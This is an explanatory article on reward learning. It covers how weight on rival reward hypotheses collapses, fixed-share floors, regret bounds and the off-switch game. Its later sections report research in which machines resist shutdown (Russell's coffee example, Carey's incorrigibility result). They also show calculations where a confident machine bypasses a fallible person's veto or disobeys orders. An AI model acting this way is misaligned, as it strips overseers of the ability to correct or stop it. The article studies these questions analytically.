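# Keeping a minimum weight on alternative reward hypotheses

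## How the weight on rival reward models disappears

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants from what the person does, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. The evidence can be a demonstration, a choice between two options, a push on a robot's arm or an order to stop. Any one of these is consistent with many different wants, so the system (the "learner") usually keeps several candidate accounts of what the person wants and spreads its belief across them. As evidence comes in, the learner shifts its belief towards the candidates that predicted it well.

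After a long run of consistent evidence, the learner may give rival reward models so little weight that its beliefs hardly change when a person later objects or changes their mind. One possible remedy is a floor, a minimum weight below which no candidate may fall. Whether a learner should have one is disputed.

### Hypotheses, human models and Bayes' rule

A reward hypothesis is a possible account of what the person wants. It gives each outcome a score. For a household robot, one hypothesis might give a high score to a cleared desk, and another to an untouched desk. The weight of a hypothesis is the probability the learner assigns to it, and the weights sum to 1.

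The learner cannot predict behaviour from scores alone, because people slip and misjudge. It also needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with given preferences acts. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as standard. Under this model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value under the reward hypothesis and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) explain in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that the person chooses at random when β is near zero and chooses only the best actions as β grows without limit.

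Given a model of how the person chooses actions, each reward hypothesis makes some actions more likely than others. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to the person's action, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) starts with every goal equally likely and updates its belief this way after each human action.

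For two hypotheses A and B the rule is easier to follow in logarithms. The odds of A over B are the weight of A divided by the weight of B, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Multiplication then becomes addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln [ P(action given A) / P(action given B) ]

The added term is the strength of the evidence, and it doesn't depend on how confident the learner was beforehand. Arbital's online explainer *Bayes' rule* recommends log-odds because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas log-odds extend without limit in both directions. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, recalls that Alan Turing used these logarithms to score evidence in codebreaking in 1940 and 1941. Turing named a unit for them, the deciban, and the smallest change that human intuition can notice is about one deciban or half a deciban.

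Online learning studies how to predict one round at a time without assumptions about where the data come from. Its central algorithm, exponential weights, uses a more general form of the same update. It gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(−η × total loss so far), where the learning rate η controls how strongly past losses affect the weights. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that this is exactly Bayes' rule when η is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the candidate gave to what happened. The log-odds between two candidates then equal the difference in their total losses. If one candidate keeps outperforming another by a steady margin, the ratio of their weights therefore grows exponentially, even if the weights aren't interpreted as beliefs.

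### One hundred answers, and then a change of mind

Suppose a learner starts with weight 0.5 on each of two hypotheses, A and B. It asks a person a series of either-or questions on which A and B always favour opposite answers. A is true, and the person's answers agree with it 80% of the time. The learner's human model uses the correct figure.

An answer for A is four times as probable under A as under B (0.8 against 0.2), so it adds ln 4 = 1.386 to the log-odds of A. An answer for B subtracts the same amount. This is about six decibans in Turing's units, which is modest evidence. On average, each answer moves the log-odds towards the truth by 0.8 × 1.386 − 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.832. More generally, Turing noted that the expected weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative.

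Modest evidence accumulates quickly. Five typical answers, four for A and one against, multiply the odds in favor of A by 64. A hundred answers bring the log-odds to about 83, which leaves B with a weight of roughly e^−83, or about 10^−36. Luck shifts the log-odds by about 11 in either direction, but B's weight remains negligible in practice.

Now suppose the person's wishes reverse, so that from answer 101 onwards B describes them and 80% of the answers agree with B. The log-odds fall as fast as they rose, so plain updating needs about 100 more answers to bring the two hypotheses level again. For nearly all of that time the learner remains almost certain of A, which still has a weight above 0.999 after 90 of the new answers.

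A floor shortens this a great deal. If the learner had never let B fall below 0.01, the log-odds at the moment of reversal would have been ln 99 = 4.595 instead of 83. Dividing by 0.832 gives 5.5, so about six answers bring the hypotheses level. (Fixed share, a rule from online learning, maintains a floor of this sort by handing a little weight back to every hypothesis each round.)

| Answers before the reversal | Weight of B, plain updating | Answers to draw level, plain updating | Answers to draw level, floor of 0.01 |
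|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015 | about 5 | about 5 |
| 10 | 0.00024 | about 10 | about 6 |
| 50 | about 10^−18 | about 50 | about 6 |
| 100 | about 10^−36 | about 100 | about 6 |

Under plain updating, recovery takes as long as the history before it. A learner that has served someone well for a thousand answers needs about a thousand more to catch up if that person completely changes their mind.

Still, the plain learner's arithmetic is correct. Its model assumes that one hypothesis was true throughout, and on that assumption two hundred answers that divide evenly between A and B are a tie. This assumption is common. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, write that preference learning assumes people act almost optimally on *stationary* preferences, and point out that this fails when people are still finding out what they like. *I've Changed My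 Mind* (2025) reported that two existing methods for inferring a person's goal struggled when the goal changed partway through a task, even though both actively prompted people to reveal it.

### Three causes of collapse

Collapse means that nearly all the weight is on one hypothesis. It is premature if later evidence would favour another. The weights look much the same whether or not the collapse is premature, but the causes differ, and so does the help a floor can give.

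Sometimes the weight on a hypothesis collapses because the learner has correctly learned that it is false. This happened to B over the first hundred answers above, when the evidence warranted a tiny weight. If the person's wishes had not changed, an answer favoring B on round 101 would have been a mistake, and a learner that updated strongly on it would have served the person worse.

Misspecification can make a learner equally confident in something false. A learner is misspecified when the true reward is missing from its hypotheses or its model of the human is wrong. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) includes an exercise in which an agent divides its belief between A and B, but the truth is C. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that the agent's belief concentrates on whichever available option is closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how badly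 one probability distribution predicts data from another. More evidence does not generally correct the error. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a poorly chosen starting belief, whose influence fades as data accumulate.

In the two-hypothesis example, suppose that the person has no preference between the options and answers at random. Neither A nor B is closer to the truth, so the log-odds do not change on average. But each answer still moves them by 1.386 in one direction or the other, and after 100 answers they are typically about 14 from where they started, which is enough to leave one hypothesis with about a millionth of the weight. In roughly three runs out of four, one hypothesis ends with a weight below 0.01. The learner becomes confident about a preference that does not exist, and chance determines which one.

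Experiments support this. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, a 2014 paper, tested ordinary Bayesian regression on data that fitted the model and on data that did not, in which about half the points were identical and uninformative. The method did excellently on the first kind of data, but on the second it predicted poorly, overestimated the accuracy of its predictions, and recovered only at very large sample sizes. The test was, in the paper's words, "evilly chosen", so the result shows that the failure can occur in a familiar kind of model, but not how often it does.

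A reward learner that lacks the right hypothesis can learn the wrong thing from a correction. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot has hypotheses about features such as distance from the table, but none about distance from people, so a learner that treats every push as informative will infer a preference about the table instead. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the learner's model of the human also leads to a large error in the inferred reward.

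The remaining cause is computational. Exact Bayesian weights can rarely be computed for realistic rewards, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that in practice one has to approximate them. Many approximations represent belief with a limited number of samples. A particle filter, for instance, holds a fixed number of copies of hypotheses ("particles") and, after new evidence, redraws them in proportion to how well each predicted it. With 1,000 particles in the running example, the expected number of copies of B drops below one after about nine answers. Soon a redraw includes no copy of B, and the filter has lost it, although nine answers the other way could still have restored its exact weight. Ensembles, which are sets of separately trained reward models whose disagreement is used as a measure of uncertainty, have a similar weakness. If the members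 come to agree, whether or not the evidence warrants it, the learner has no alternative left to shift towards.

Giving a hypothesis zero weight is worse than giving it a very small weight. Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it, so no amount of evidence can raise it from zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. Software can break this rule by accident if it stores B's weight as an ordinary double-precision number, which rounds to zero after about 900 answers in the example. Storing the logarithm of the weight avoids this.

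A floor therefore helps in only some of these cases. If B is on the list and the wishes change, the floor keeps enough weight on B for new evidence to raise it. A floor also prevents weights from being rounded to zero, and it can protect against careless resampling if the software reserves particles for each hypothesis. It doesn't help with C, because C was never on the list.

### Assistance games

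Much of the argument about floors concerns assistance games, which model how a machine should use its uncertainty about the reward. A human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which stays fixed throughout the game, but only the human knows what it is. The machine does best by working out what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formally defined the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and it is usually called CIRL after that title. They proved that both players can act optimally using only the current state of the world and the machine's current belief about the reward, so the machine's weights on reward hypotheses contain everything it needs to remember about the person.

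For years researchers solved only toy versions of the problem, with about ten candidate goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals. No program can list weights for that many hypotheses, so a neural network predicts the goal from what the player does. The assistant could respond to corrections. After it built the walls too high and saw the player break one block, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

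Corrections can also fail while the rival hypothesis still has substantial weight. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyse a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes and interprets each of the person's moves by plain Bayesian inference. At the crucial step, the only move that favours the true shape is twice as likely under that shape as under the other, so it adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the log-odds. If the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, it still considers that shape more likely after the move, and the person cannot stop it from completing the wrong structure. This can happen when the true shape has a weight of 0.3, far above any floor mentioned so far. The correction fails because a single action conveys too little when the robot assumes that the person is only building, and not also signalling which shape they want.

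There are four positions on whether to keep a minimum weight on every reward hypothesis. Supporters who draw on online learning argue that a learner that keeps some weight on every hypothesis can do nearly as well as one told in advance when the best hypothesis will change, if it changes only a few times. Those who draw on assistance games argue that a machine unsure of the reward has a reason to let the person approve, veto or stop its actions. Advocates of calibrated updating reply that weights should match the evidence, and that a designer who expects the person's wishes to change should build that expectation into the model. The most sceptical position is that no minimum weight guarantees deference, because a machine that defers only to learn has no reason to defer once it expects to learn nothing more. Carey (2017) also showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a mistaken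 reward function can lead a machine to ignore a shutdown order whatever its weights are.

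## The case for a floor: guarantees when the best hypothesis changes

The plain learner in the two-hypothesis example took about as long to give up hypothesis A as it had spent becoming sure of it. In the 1990s, online-learning researchers studied a more general form of this problem, in which a learner combines several sources of advice and the best source may change without warning. They proved that if the learner keeps a minimum weight on every source in the way they proposed, its loss on any sequence of data exceeds that of the best switching strategy by only a limited amount.

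### Regret against one expert and against several

Researchers call this setting prediction with expert advice. An expert is any source of predictions, such as a person or a formula. In each of T rounds, the learner spreads weights that sum to 1 over d experts. It then receives each expert's loss, a number from 0 (a perfect prediction) to 1 (the worst possible), and its own loss is the weighted average of these losses. For example, if the learner puts weight 0.9 on an expert with loss 0 and weight 0.1 on an expert with loss 1, its own loss is 0.1.

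If every expert is bad, no learner can do well. The theory therefore measures regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a comparison strategy chosen with hindsight. The usual comparison is the single expert that did best over all T rounds. With a learning rate η suited to T, exponential weights has regret of at most √((T/2) ln d), so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

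Lu and Zhang (2019) argue in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* that the usual regret is only meaningful when one expert performs well throughout. Shifting regret instead compares the learner with a strategy that can switch experts up to m times, which is harder to match.

Exponential weights can fail badly against a comparison that switches between experts. Suppose two experts have losses of (0, 1) in each round of the first half and (1, 0) in each round of the second. By halfway, the first expert's weight is e^(ηT/2) times the second's. Each later round divides that ratio by e^η, so the weights become equal only at the end. The learner's total loss is between T/2 and T/2 + 1/2, whatever the learning rate. A comparison that switches once, at halfway, has zero loss, so over 1,000 rounds the learner's shifting regret is about 500.

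Yet this learner is almost perfect by the usual measure, regret against the best fixed expert. Each expert loses T/2 over the whole run, and the learner's regret is at most 1/2. Tuning a constant learning rate can't bring the learner's loss below T/2, because exponential weights with equal starting weights then never loses less than the best fixed expert (a consequence of Jensen's inequality). *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* (2021) shows that a common version whose learning rate falls over time can beat the best fixed expert, but by at most order √(T ln d). So when every fixed expert does poorly over the whole run, the learner does too, even if switching between experts would have done well.

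### Two ways to keep a floor

Herbster and Warmuth (1998) introduced the standard remedy, fixed share, in *Tracking the Best Expert*. Each round has two steps:

1. **Loss update.** Multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss), then rescale so that the weights sum to 1. This is ordinary exponential weights.
2. **Share update.** Set each expert's new weight to α/d + (1 − α) × its weight after step 1.

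The share update takes a small fraction α of all the weight, called the sharing rate, and divides it equally among the d experts, so no weight can fall below α/d. With ten experts and α = 0.004, the floor is 0.0004. An expert whose weight has dropped to one in a billion rises to just over 0.0004, while a leader with 0.99 drops to 0.9864. The original version divides the fraction taken from each expert among only the other experts. The two versions are the same once α is rescaled by a factor of d/(d − 1).

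The next loss update must start from the shared weights. If the learner instead keeps exponential weights running in the background and blends in a little of every expert only when predicting, the background weights will collapse as before, and the learner will be almost as slow to recover. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (2015) makes this point about a closely related algorithm, whose proof depends on feeding the mixed weights back into the update.

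The alternative is a projection. Herbster and Warmuth (2001), in *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor*, developed the technique of moving the learner's weights back into a suitable region at the end of each round. Here that region contains all sets of weights in which every expert has at least α/d. After the loss update, the learner picks the point in the region that is closest to its current weights, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. In effect it raises any weight below the floor to exactly α/d and scales the others down by a common factor to pay for it. (If scaling pushes another weight below the floor, that one also stops at α/d.)

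The projected update changes nothing while all weights are above the floor. Fixed share moves weight from strong experts to weak ones in every round, even when no weight is below the floor. But it is simpler to compute, and the two methods have nearly the same guarantees.

### The two theorems and why they hold

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, analysed both methods together. Suppose the comparison follows one expert at a time and switches m times. Their theorem for the projected update is:

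regret ≤ (ln d)/η + (m/η) ln(d/α) + (η/8 + α)T

Their theorem for fixed share is:

regret ≤ (ln d)/η + (m/η) ln(d/α) + ((T − 1 − m)/η) ln(1/(1 − α)) + ηT/8

Both hold for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1, and for every comparison with m switches.

The proof for fixed share starts from a bound on a single round. For any expert,

learner's loss − expert's loss ≤ (1/η) ln(expert's weight after the loss update / its weight before) + η/8

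So if the learner does much worse than some expert in a round, that expert's weight must grow. The term η/8 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the gap between an average of losses and its exponential counterpart.

When we add up these bounds over a stretch in which the comparison stays with one expert, the logarithms nearly cancel from one round to the next, because the weight after one round is almost the weight before the next. This leaves the logarithm of the expert's final weight divided by its starting weight. Each time the learner does worse than the expert, the expert's weight grows, but it can't exceed 1, so the sum is at most ln(1/starting weight).

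The bound therefore depends on how much weight an expert has when the comparison switches to it. The first expert starts with 1/d, which contributes ln d. At a later switch, the new expert may have been wrong for hundreds of rounds, but the floor guarantees it a weight of at least α/d. So ln(1/weight) is at most ln(d/α), and the theorem includes this amount once for each switch. Without a floor, ln(1/weight) has no such limit. In the half-and-half example, the second expert's weight at halfway is about e^(−ηT/2), so ln(1/weight) is about ηT/2. Dividing by η gives T/2, which is the loss that exponential weights incurred.

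The logarithms don't cancel exactly, because the share update takes up to a fraction α of an expert's weight between rounds. This adds ln(1/(1 − α)) to the bound for fixed share in each round without a switch. The bound for the projected update instead grows by αT in total, because the proof has to compare the update with a strategy that also satisfies the floor.

Even a very small floor is useful, because the penalty for each switch grows only with the logarithm of 1/floor. Making the floor 10,000 times smaller, from one in a hundred to one in a million, raises ln(1/floor) from 4.6 to 13.8, which only triples the penalty.

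The theorems also cover gradual change. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues allow comparisons that divide weight among several experts, and they measure change by the total weight that moves. Shifting all the weight from one expert to another over 100 rounds, one percentage point at a time, counts as a single switch.

In the half-and-half example with 1,000 rounds, suppose the designer chooses α = 0.001 and the η that minimises the fixed-share bound for one switch, which is about 0.27. The theorem then limits regret to 68. The actual regret is about 26, compared with 500 for exponential weights, and the two experts have equal weight about 21 rounds after the change.

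### Ten experts, a thousand rounds and four switches

In a larger example, d = 10, T = 1,000 and the comparison switches four times. The sharing rate that minimises the fixed-share regret bound is the number of switches divided by the number of chances to switch, 4/999, or about 0.004. The best learning rate is then about 0.548.

| Part of the fixed-share bound | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the first expert | (ln 10)/η | 4.2 |
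| Recovering after four switches | 4 ln(10/0.004)/η | 57.1 |
| Sharing weight in rounds without a switch | 995 ln(1/0.996)/η | 7.3 |
| Cost of the learning rate | 1,000η/8 | 68.5 |
| Total | | 137.1 |

With the same α and its own best learning rate, the projected update has a bound of about 134. The fixed-share bound isn't better for these numbers, although Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe it as slightly better, but the difference is too small to matter.

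Plain exponential weights has a smaller bound, about 34, but it only limits regret against a single fixed expert. Suppose a different expert is perfect in each block of 200 rounds, and every expert is always wrong outside its own block. The best fixed expert then loses 800. Exponential weights loses at least that much, and at most 834. The comparison that switches to the perfect expert in each block loses nothing, so fixed share loses at most 137.

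A learner that knew the four switching times in advance could restart exponential weights at each one. Its bound would be about 15 for each block, or 76 in all. Abernethy and Saint Croix (2013) compare this kind of bound with fixed share's in their lecture notes *Fixed Share Forecaster*. The two have the same form, except that fixed share's has an extra ln T inside the square root because the switches can come at any time. In this example, not knowing the times adds 61 to the bound.

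There is also a brute-force method. In *Online Learning with Shifting and Drifting Experts*, Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) describe treating every possible schedule of switches as an expert in its own right, and running an ordinary algorithm over all of them. With ten experts, 1,000 rounds and up to four switches, there are about 2.7 × 10^15 schedules. Exponential weights over that many would have a bound of about 133. Fixed share comes within 4 of this while storing only ten weights. (This works because fixed share is mathematically equivalent to giving every schedule a prior weight and updating them all, a fact that advocates of calibrated updating use for their own side.)

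This protection weakens the guarantee when one expert is best throughout. Fixed share with the settings above then has a bound of about 80, compared with 34 for exponential weights tuned for that case. Most of the difference comes from the higher learning rate, which makes the learner respond faster to noise as well as to change. A designer who sets α and η has to guess how often the best expert will change, which is a serious practical difficulty.

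A better algorithm could not avoid most of the extra loss in the worst case. Lu and Zhang report that the general form of the bound, which is √(mT ln(dT/m)) up to a constant factor when m is at least 1, cannot be improved. They obtain much smaller bounds when the best sequence of experts has low losses, or when losses change slowly from round to round.

The penalty for a switch can be smaller if the switches follow a pattern. In this example, the penalty for one switch is ln(d/α) = 7.82. Of this, ln(1/α) = 5.52 comes from not knowing when the switch will happen, and ln d = 2.30 comes from not knowing which expert will be best next. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) shows that the learner can reduce the second part by sharing more weight with experts that are likely to be best next. In Hu's experiments, a neural network chose how much weight to share and with which experts.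 It had the lowest average shifting regret on all seven kinds of changing synthetic data.

Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, study the case where the best expert keeps switching among a small set. Their learner shares weight according to its own past weights, so an expert that once had high weight gets more back than one that never did. If only two experts out of 1,000 are ever best, identifying the pair adds ln 499,500 = 13.1 to the learner's loss, and picking between them adds ln 2 = 0.7 at each switch. With fixed share, each switch adds ln 1,000 = 6.9. The method loses more than fixed share on the timing of switches, but its total loss is lower when earlier experts become best again many times.

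### Guarantees for any stretch of time

A bound on total regret does not restrict when losses occur, so a learner could satisfy it by predicting well for months and then very badly for the week after a change. Adaptive regret addresses this by measuring, for any interval of rounds, the learner's loss minus the loss of the expert that was best in that interval.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that fixed share also keeps this kind of regret low. With suitable settings, its regret on every interval of up to τ rounds is at most √((τ/2) ln(edτ)), where e is the base of natural logarithms. For d = 10 experts and intervals of up to 100 rounds, that is about 20, whether the interval starts at round 50 or round 5,000. Plain exponential weights has no similar guarantee. In the half-and-half example with T = 1,000, its regret over the 100 rounds after the change is almost 100.

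Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, worked out the exact worst-case regret over an interval. They use logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. In the worst case, the expert that will be best in the interval gives probability zero to what happens in the round just before it, and loses all its weight. The share update then raises that expert's weight to the floor. During the interval, every other expert gives probability zero to what happens. With ten experts and a floor of 0.0004, the worst possible regret over a 100-round interval is 8.2, of which 7.8 comes from starting at the floor.

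They also found that the interval guarantee is more basic, because adding up the bounds for the stretches between switches gives the standard shifting-regret bound for fixed share. Any algorithm's worst-case adaptive regret is at least that of some version of fixed share, possibly with a sharing rate that varies over time, so no algorithm does better across all intervals. Fixed share is also equivalent to two earlier approaches, one that restarts the learner in every round and one that adds imaginary experts who "wake up" at different times.

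### From experts to reward hypotheses

To apply this to reward learning, we can treat each reward hypothesis, together with the human model, as an expert, and each choice by the person as a round. The hypothesis assigns a probability to each option, and its loss can be the total probability it gave to the options the person didn't choose. The learner's loss is then calculated the same way from its own weighted prediction. The theory requires the learner to see every expert's loss in each round, which a reward learner can do by scoring all its hypotheses on the same choice.

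Logarithmic loss fits even better. With a learning rate of 1, fixed share becomes ordinary Bayesian updating followed by a small redistribution of weight, and the guarantee improves because the term ηT/8 disappears. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives general rates for shifting regret, which grows as √(Tm ln(dT)) for ordinary bounded losses but only as m ln(dT) for a class that includes logarithmic loss.

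For ten hypotheses, 1,000 choices, four switches and α = 0.004, the bound on extra logarithmic loss is 2.3 + 31.3 + 4.0 = 37.6, or less than 0.04 per choice. Plain Bayesian updating has a bound of 2.3, but that bound applies only to a comparison with one fixed hypothesis.

In the earlier example, the person's wishes reverse after 100 answers. Over the next 100, the plain learner's logarithmic loss is about 82 higher than that of a learner told to switch to B. Under fixed share with α = 0.02, which gives the same floor of 0.01 as before, the excess is at most 6.6, of which 4.6 comes from starting at the floor and 2.0 from the weight that sharing moves away from B once B is in the lead.

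Engineers already use fixed share in training language models. *Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes GAIA, a system built by a team at Amazon. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, and GAIA selects which examples to use next. It has a fixed set of strategies for scoring the training examples, and it shifts weight towards those whose rankings match the measured usefulness of recent examples. The team rejected standard Bayesian updating because the model changes as it learns, so an example that was useful early on may be useless later. They say that under Bayesian updating the weights settle on whichever strategy did best early on and "cannot recover". More exactly, recovery may take longer than the training run. They used fixed share instead, which gives each of their m strategies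 a floor of α/m.

GAIA outperformed existing selection methods on three datasets. This is weak evidence for the floor alone, because the comparisons tested a whole system with several new parts. The strategies in GAIA also pick data rather than describe what a person wants. GAIA does show that the method is practical at this scale. Wang and colleagues couldn't observe how often the best strategy changed, so they chose α and the learning rate by trying a small grid of values.

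The online-learning argument's greatest strength is that it assumes so little. Adamskiy and colleagues make no assumptions about where the data come from. The person may change their mind at random, because of an argument with a friend, or in whatever way is worst for the learner. The best hypothesis may even change while the person's wishes stay the same, for instance if their circumstances change and a different flawed hypothesis starts to predict better. The designer doesn't have to model any of this or assume how many switches will occur. The theorem holds for every number of switches at once, with a guarantee that weakens as the number grows.

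However, the guarantee is relative to the hypotheses on the list. If the true reward is missing, low regret means only that the learner predicted about as well as the best switching sequence of wrong hypotheses. The robot with no hypothesis about distance from people could have very low regret and still misread every push on its arm. Regret also can't be used to distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same choices in every situation so far but disagree about one that hasn't come up.

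Very long lists of hypotheses are also a problem. The bound grows only with the logarithm of d, so a million hypotheses are manageable, but the Minecraft building assistant described earlier faced more than 10^400 possible goals. With that many, the bound for 1,000 rounds and four switches exceeds 1,500, which is uninformative because no learner can lose more than 1,000. An equal floor for each goal would also be smaller than 10^−402, too small for an ordinary double-precision number to store.

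The theorems also don't make the learner's actions safe. They limit only prediction errors, and the loss in any round is at most 1. A household robot that wrongly predicts that its owner wants the desk cleared has made the same error whether it then moves a coffee cup or shreds a passport. In the half-and-half example, fixed share still favoured the wrong expert for about 21 rounds after the change. That delay is short for a forecaster, but a robot could do something irreversible in any one of those rounds.

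Finally, regret compares the machine's predictions with those of another sequence of hypotheses only on the choices the person actually made. But a machine that acts on its predictions also influences what the person does next. If it clears the desk every morning, the owner may stop leaving papers there. The machine would then never see the choices that would have counted against its leading hypothesis, and its regret would stay low.

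## The case from deference: why uncertainty makes correction welcome

Online learning's guarantees limit how badly a learner predicts, but a machine that acts can also prevent people from correcting it. Almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Supporters of assistance games argue that a machine trying to help also has a reason to accept an order to stop, because the order gives it useful information. If they are right, keeping some weight on alternative reward hypotheses also preserves the machine's reason to accept correction.

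### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, made the argument precise. A machine is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the machine has only a belief about it. The machine moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person, for a payoff of U
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0
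- announce the action and wait, after which the person either lets it go ahead (payoff U) or switches the machine off (payoff 0)

Person and machine share the payoff, and the machine defers if it waits. Its incentive to do so, Δ, is the expected payoff of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U.

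Suppose the machine gives weight 0.9 to a hypothesis on which the action is worth +1, and 0.1 to one on which it is worth −1. Acting has an expected payoff of 0.8. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting yields +1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 0.9. The difference, Δ = 0.1, is the expected loss that the person's veto prevents.

Theorem 1 covers a rational person, who allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Δ is then never negative, whatever the machine believes, and it is strictly positive if the machine gives some weight both to U being above 0 and to U being below 0. The machine loses nothing by waiting, even if it is almost sure that the action is good, because the person stops only actions that the machine would also reject if U were known.

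A floor supports deference only if it keeps weight on hypotheses under which the action does harm. A machine that can't tell whether an action is worth 1 or 100 is very uncertain, but it has no reason to wait, because it should act either way.

The person's decision must also depend on U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be a gamble between U and 0, and the machine would do at least as well by picking whichever it expected to be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a classical result in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions whether real machines would fit this pattern. They might not value learning, and even if they do, they might not learn what the person prefers.

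### What happens as the machine becomes certain

Most people do make mistakes, and then the machine's confidence matters much more. Theorem 2 applies when the machine's belief about U is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The slope π′ is the person's responsiveness, meaning how much more likely they are to allow an action if it is slightly better. C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The subtracted term is how much value waiting would lose if the person overruled the machine for reasons unrelated to U. The added term is the benefit of the link between overruling and U, and it grows with the variance of the machine's belief.

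The table below illustrates this for a mean of 0.75. The fallible person allows an action with probability Φ(U/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and so wrongly stops an action worth 0.75 about 7% of the time. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the Boltzmann model of human choice, which gives a similar curve but messier arithmetic.)

| Standard deviation of the machine's belief | Δ with a rational person | Δ with a fallible person |
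|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | −0.028 |
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | −0.049 |
| 0 (certain) | 0 | −0.050 |

With a rational person, the incentive to wait almost vanishes as the machine becomes certain, but it never turns negative. Collapse alone therefore doesn't make the machine bypass a person it believes to be infallible, although even a slight disadvantage to waiting would outweigh a margin of 0.0001. With the fallible person, Δ turns negative once the standard deviation drops below about 0.65, and the machine then expects to do better by acting without permission. A corollary in the paper states that when the machine is completely certain, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational.

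This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied the same process over many rounds. In each round a person gives a robot an order, and the robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever seems best on that estimate. If its estimate converges on the truth, the share of orders it obeys converges on the share that are optimal. It eventually disobeys only mistaken orders, and on average the person is better off than with a robot that always obeys.

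So if Δ is negative and the machine's beliefs are accurate, waiting is worse for the person on average, and a floor that made the machine wait would lower the expected payoff. The argument for a floor has to be that the beliefs may be wrong. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, while one with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient. They concluded that designers should err on the side of obedience, partly by giving robots a richer model than they may need.

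### How much weight does deference need?

We can work out how large a floor would have to be in a simple case. Suppose the action is worth +g under the leading hypothesis A and −L under the rival B. B has weight e, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability q, whichever hypothesis is true. The expected payoffs are:

- acting: (1 − e)g − eL
- waiting: (1 − e)(1 − q)g − eqL

Waiting gives up qg when A is true, because the person sometimes stops a good action. It saves (1 − q)L when B is true, because the person usually stops a bad one. It therefore beats acting when

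e/(1 − e) > qg / ((1 − q)L)

As an illustration, the weight that B must exceed is:

| Person's error rate | Loss equal to gain | Loss 10 times the gain | Loss 100 times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.4% | 0.25% |

No single floor is enough for every decision. When a mistake would do as much harm as success would do good, the rival's weight has to exceed the person's error rate. When the possible harm is much greater than the possible good, a far smaller weight is enough. This helps because people most need to be able to stop a machine when the possible harm is large.

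Considering how the machine would update on an order to stop also shows why the error rate sets the threshold. Waiting commits the machine to obey, so waiting is worthwhile only if an order to stop would convince it that stopping is better. With a 5% error rate, that order is 19 times as probable under B as under A, so it multiplies the odds of B by 19. With equal stakes, B must be more likely than A after the order. It therefore needs odds of more than 1 to 19 beforehand, which is a weight of more than 5%.

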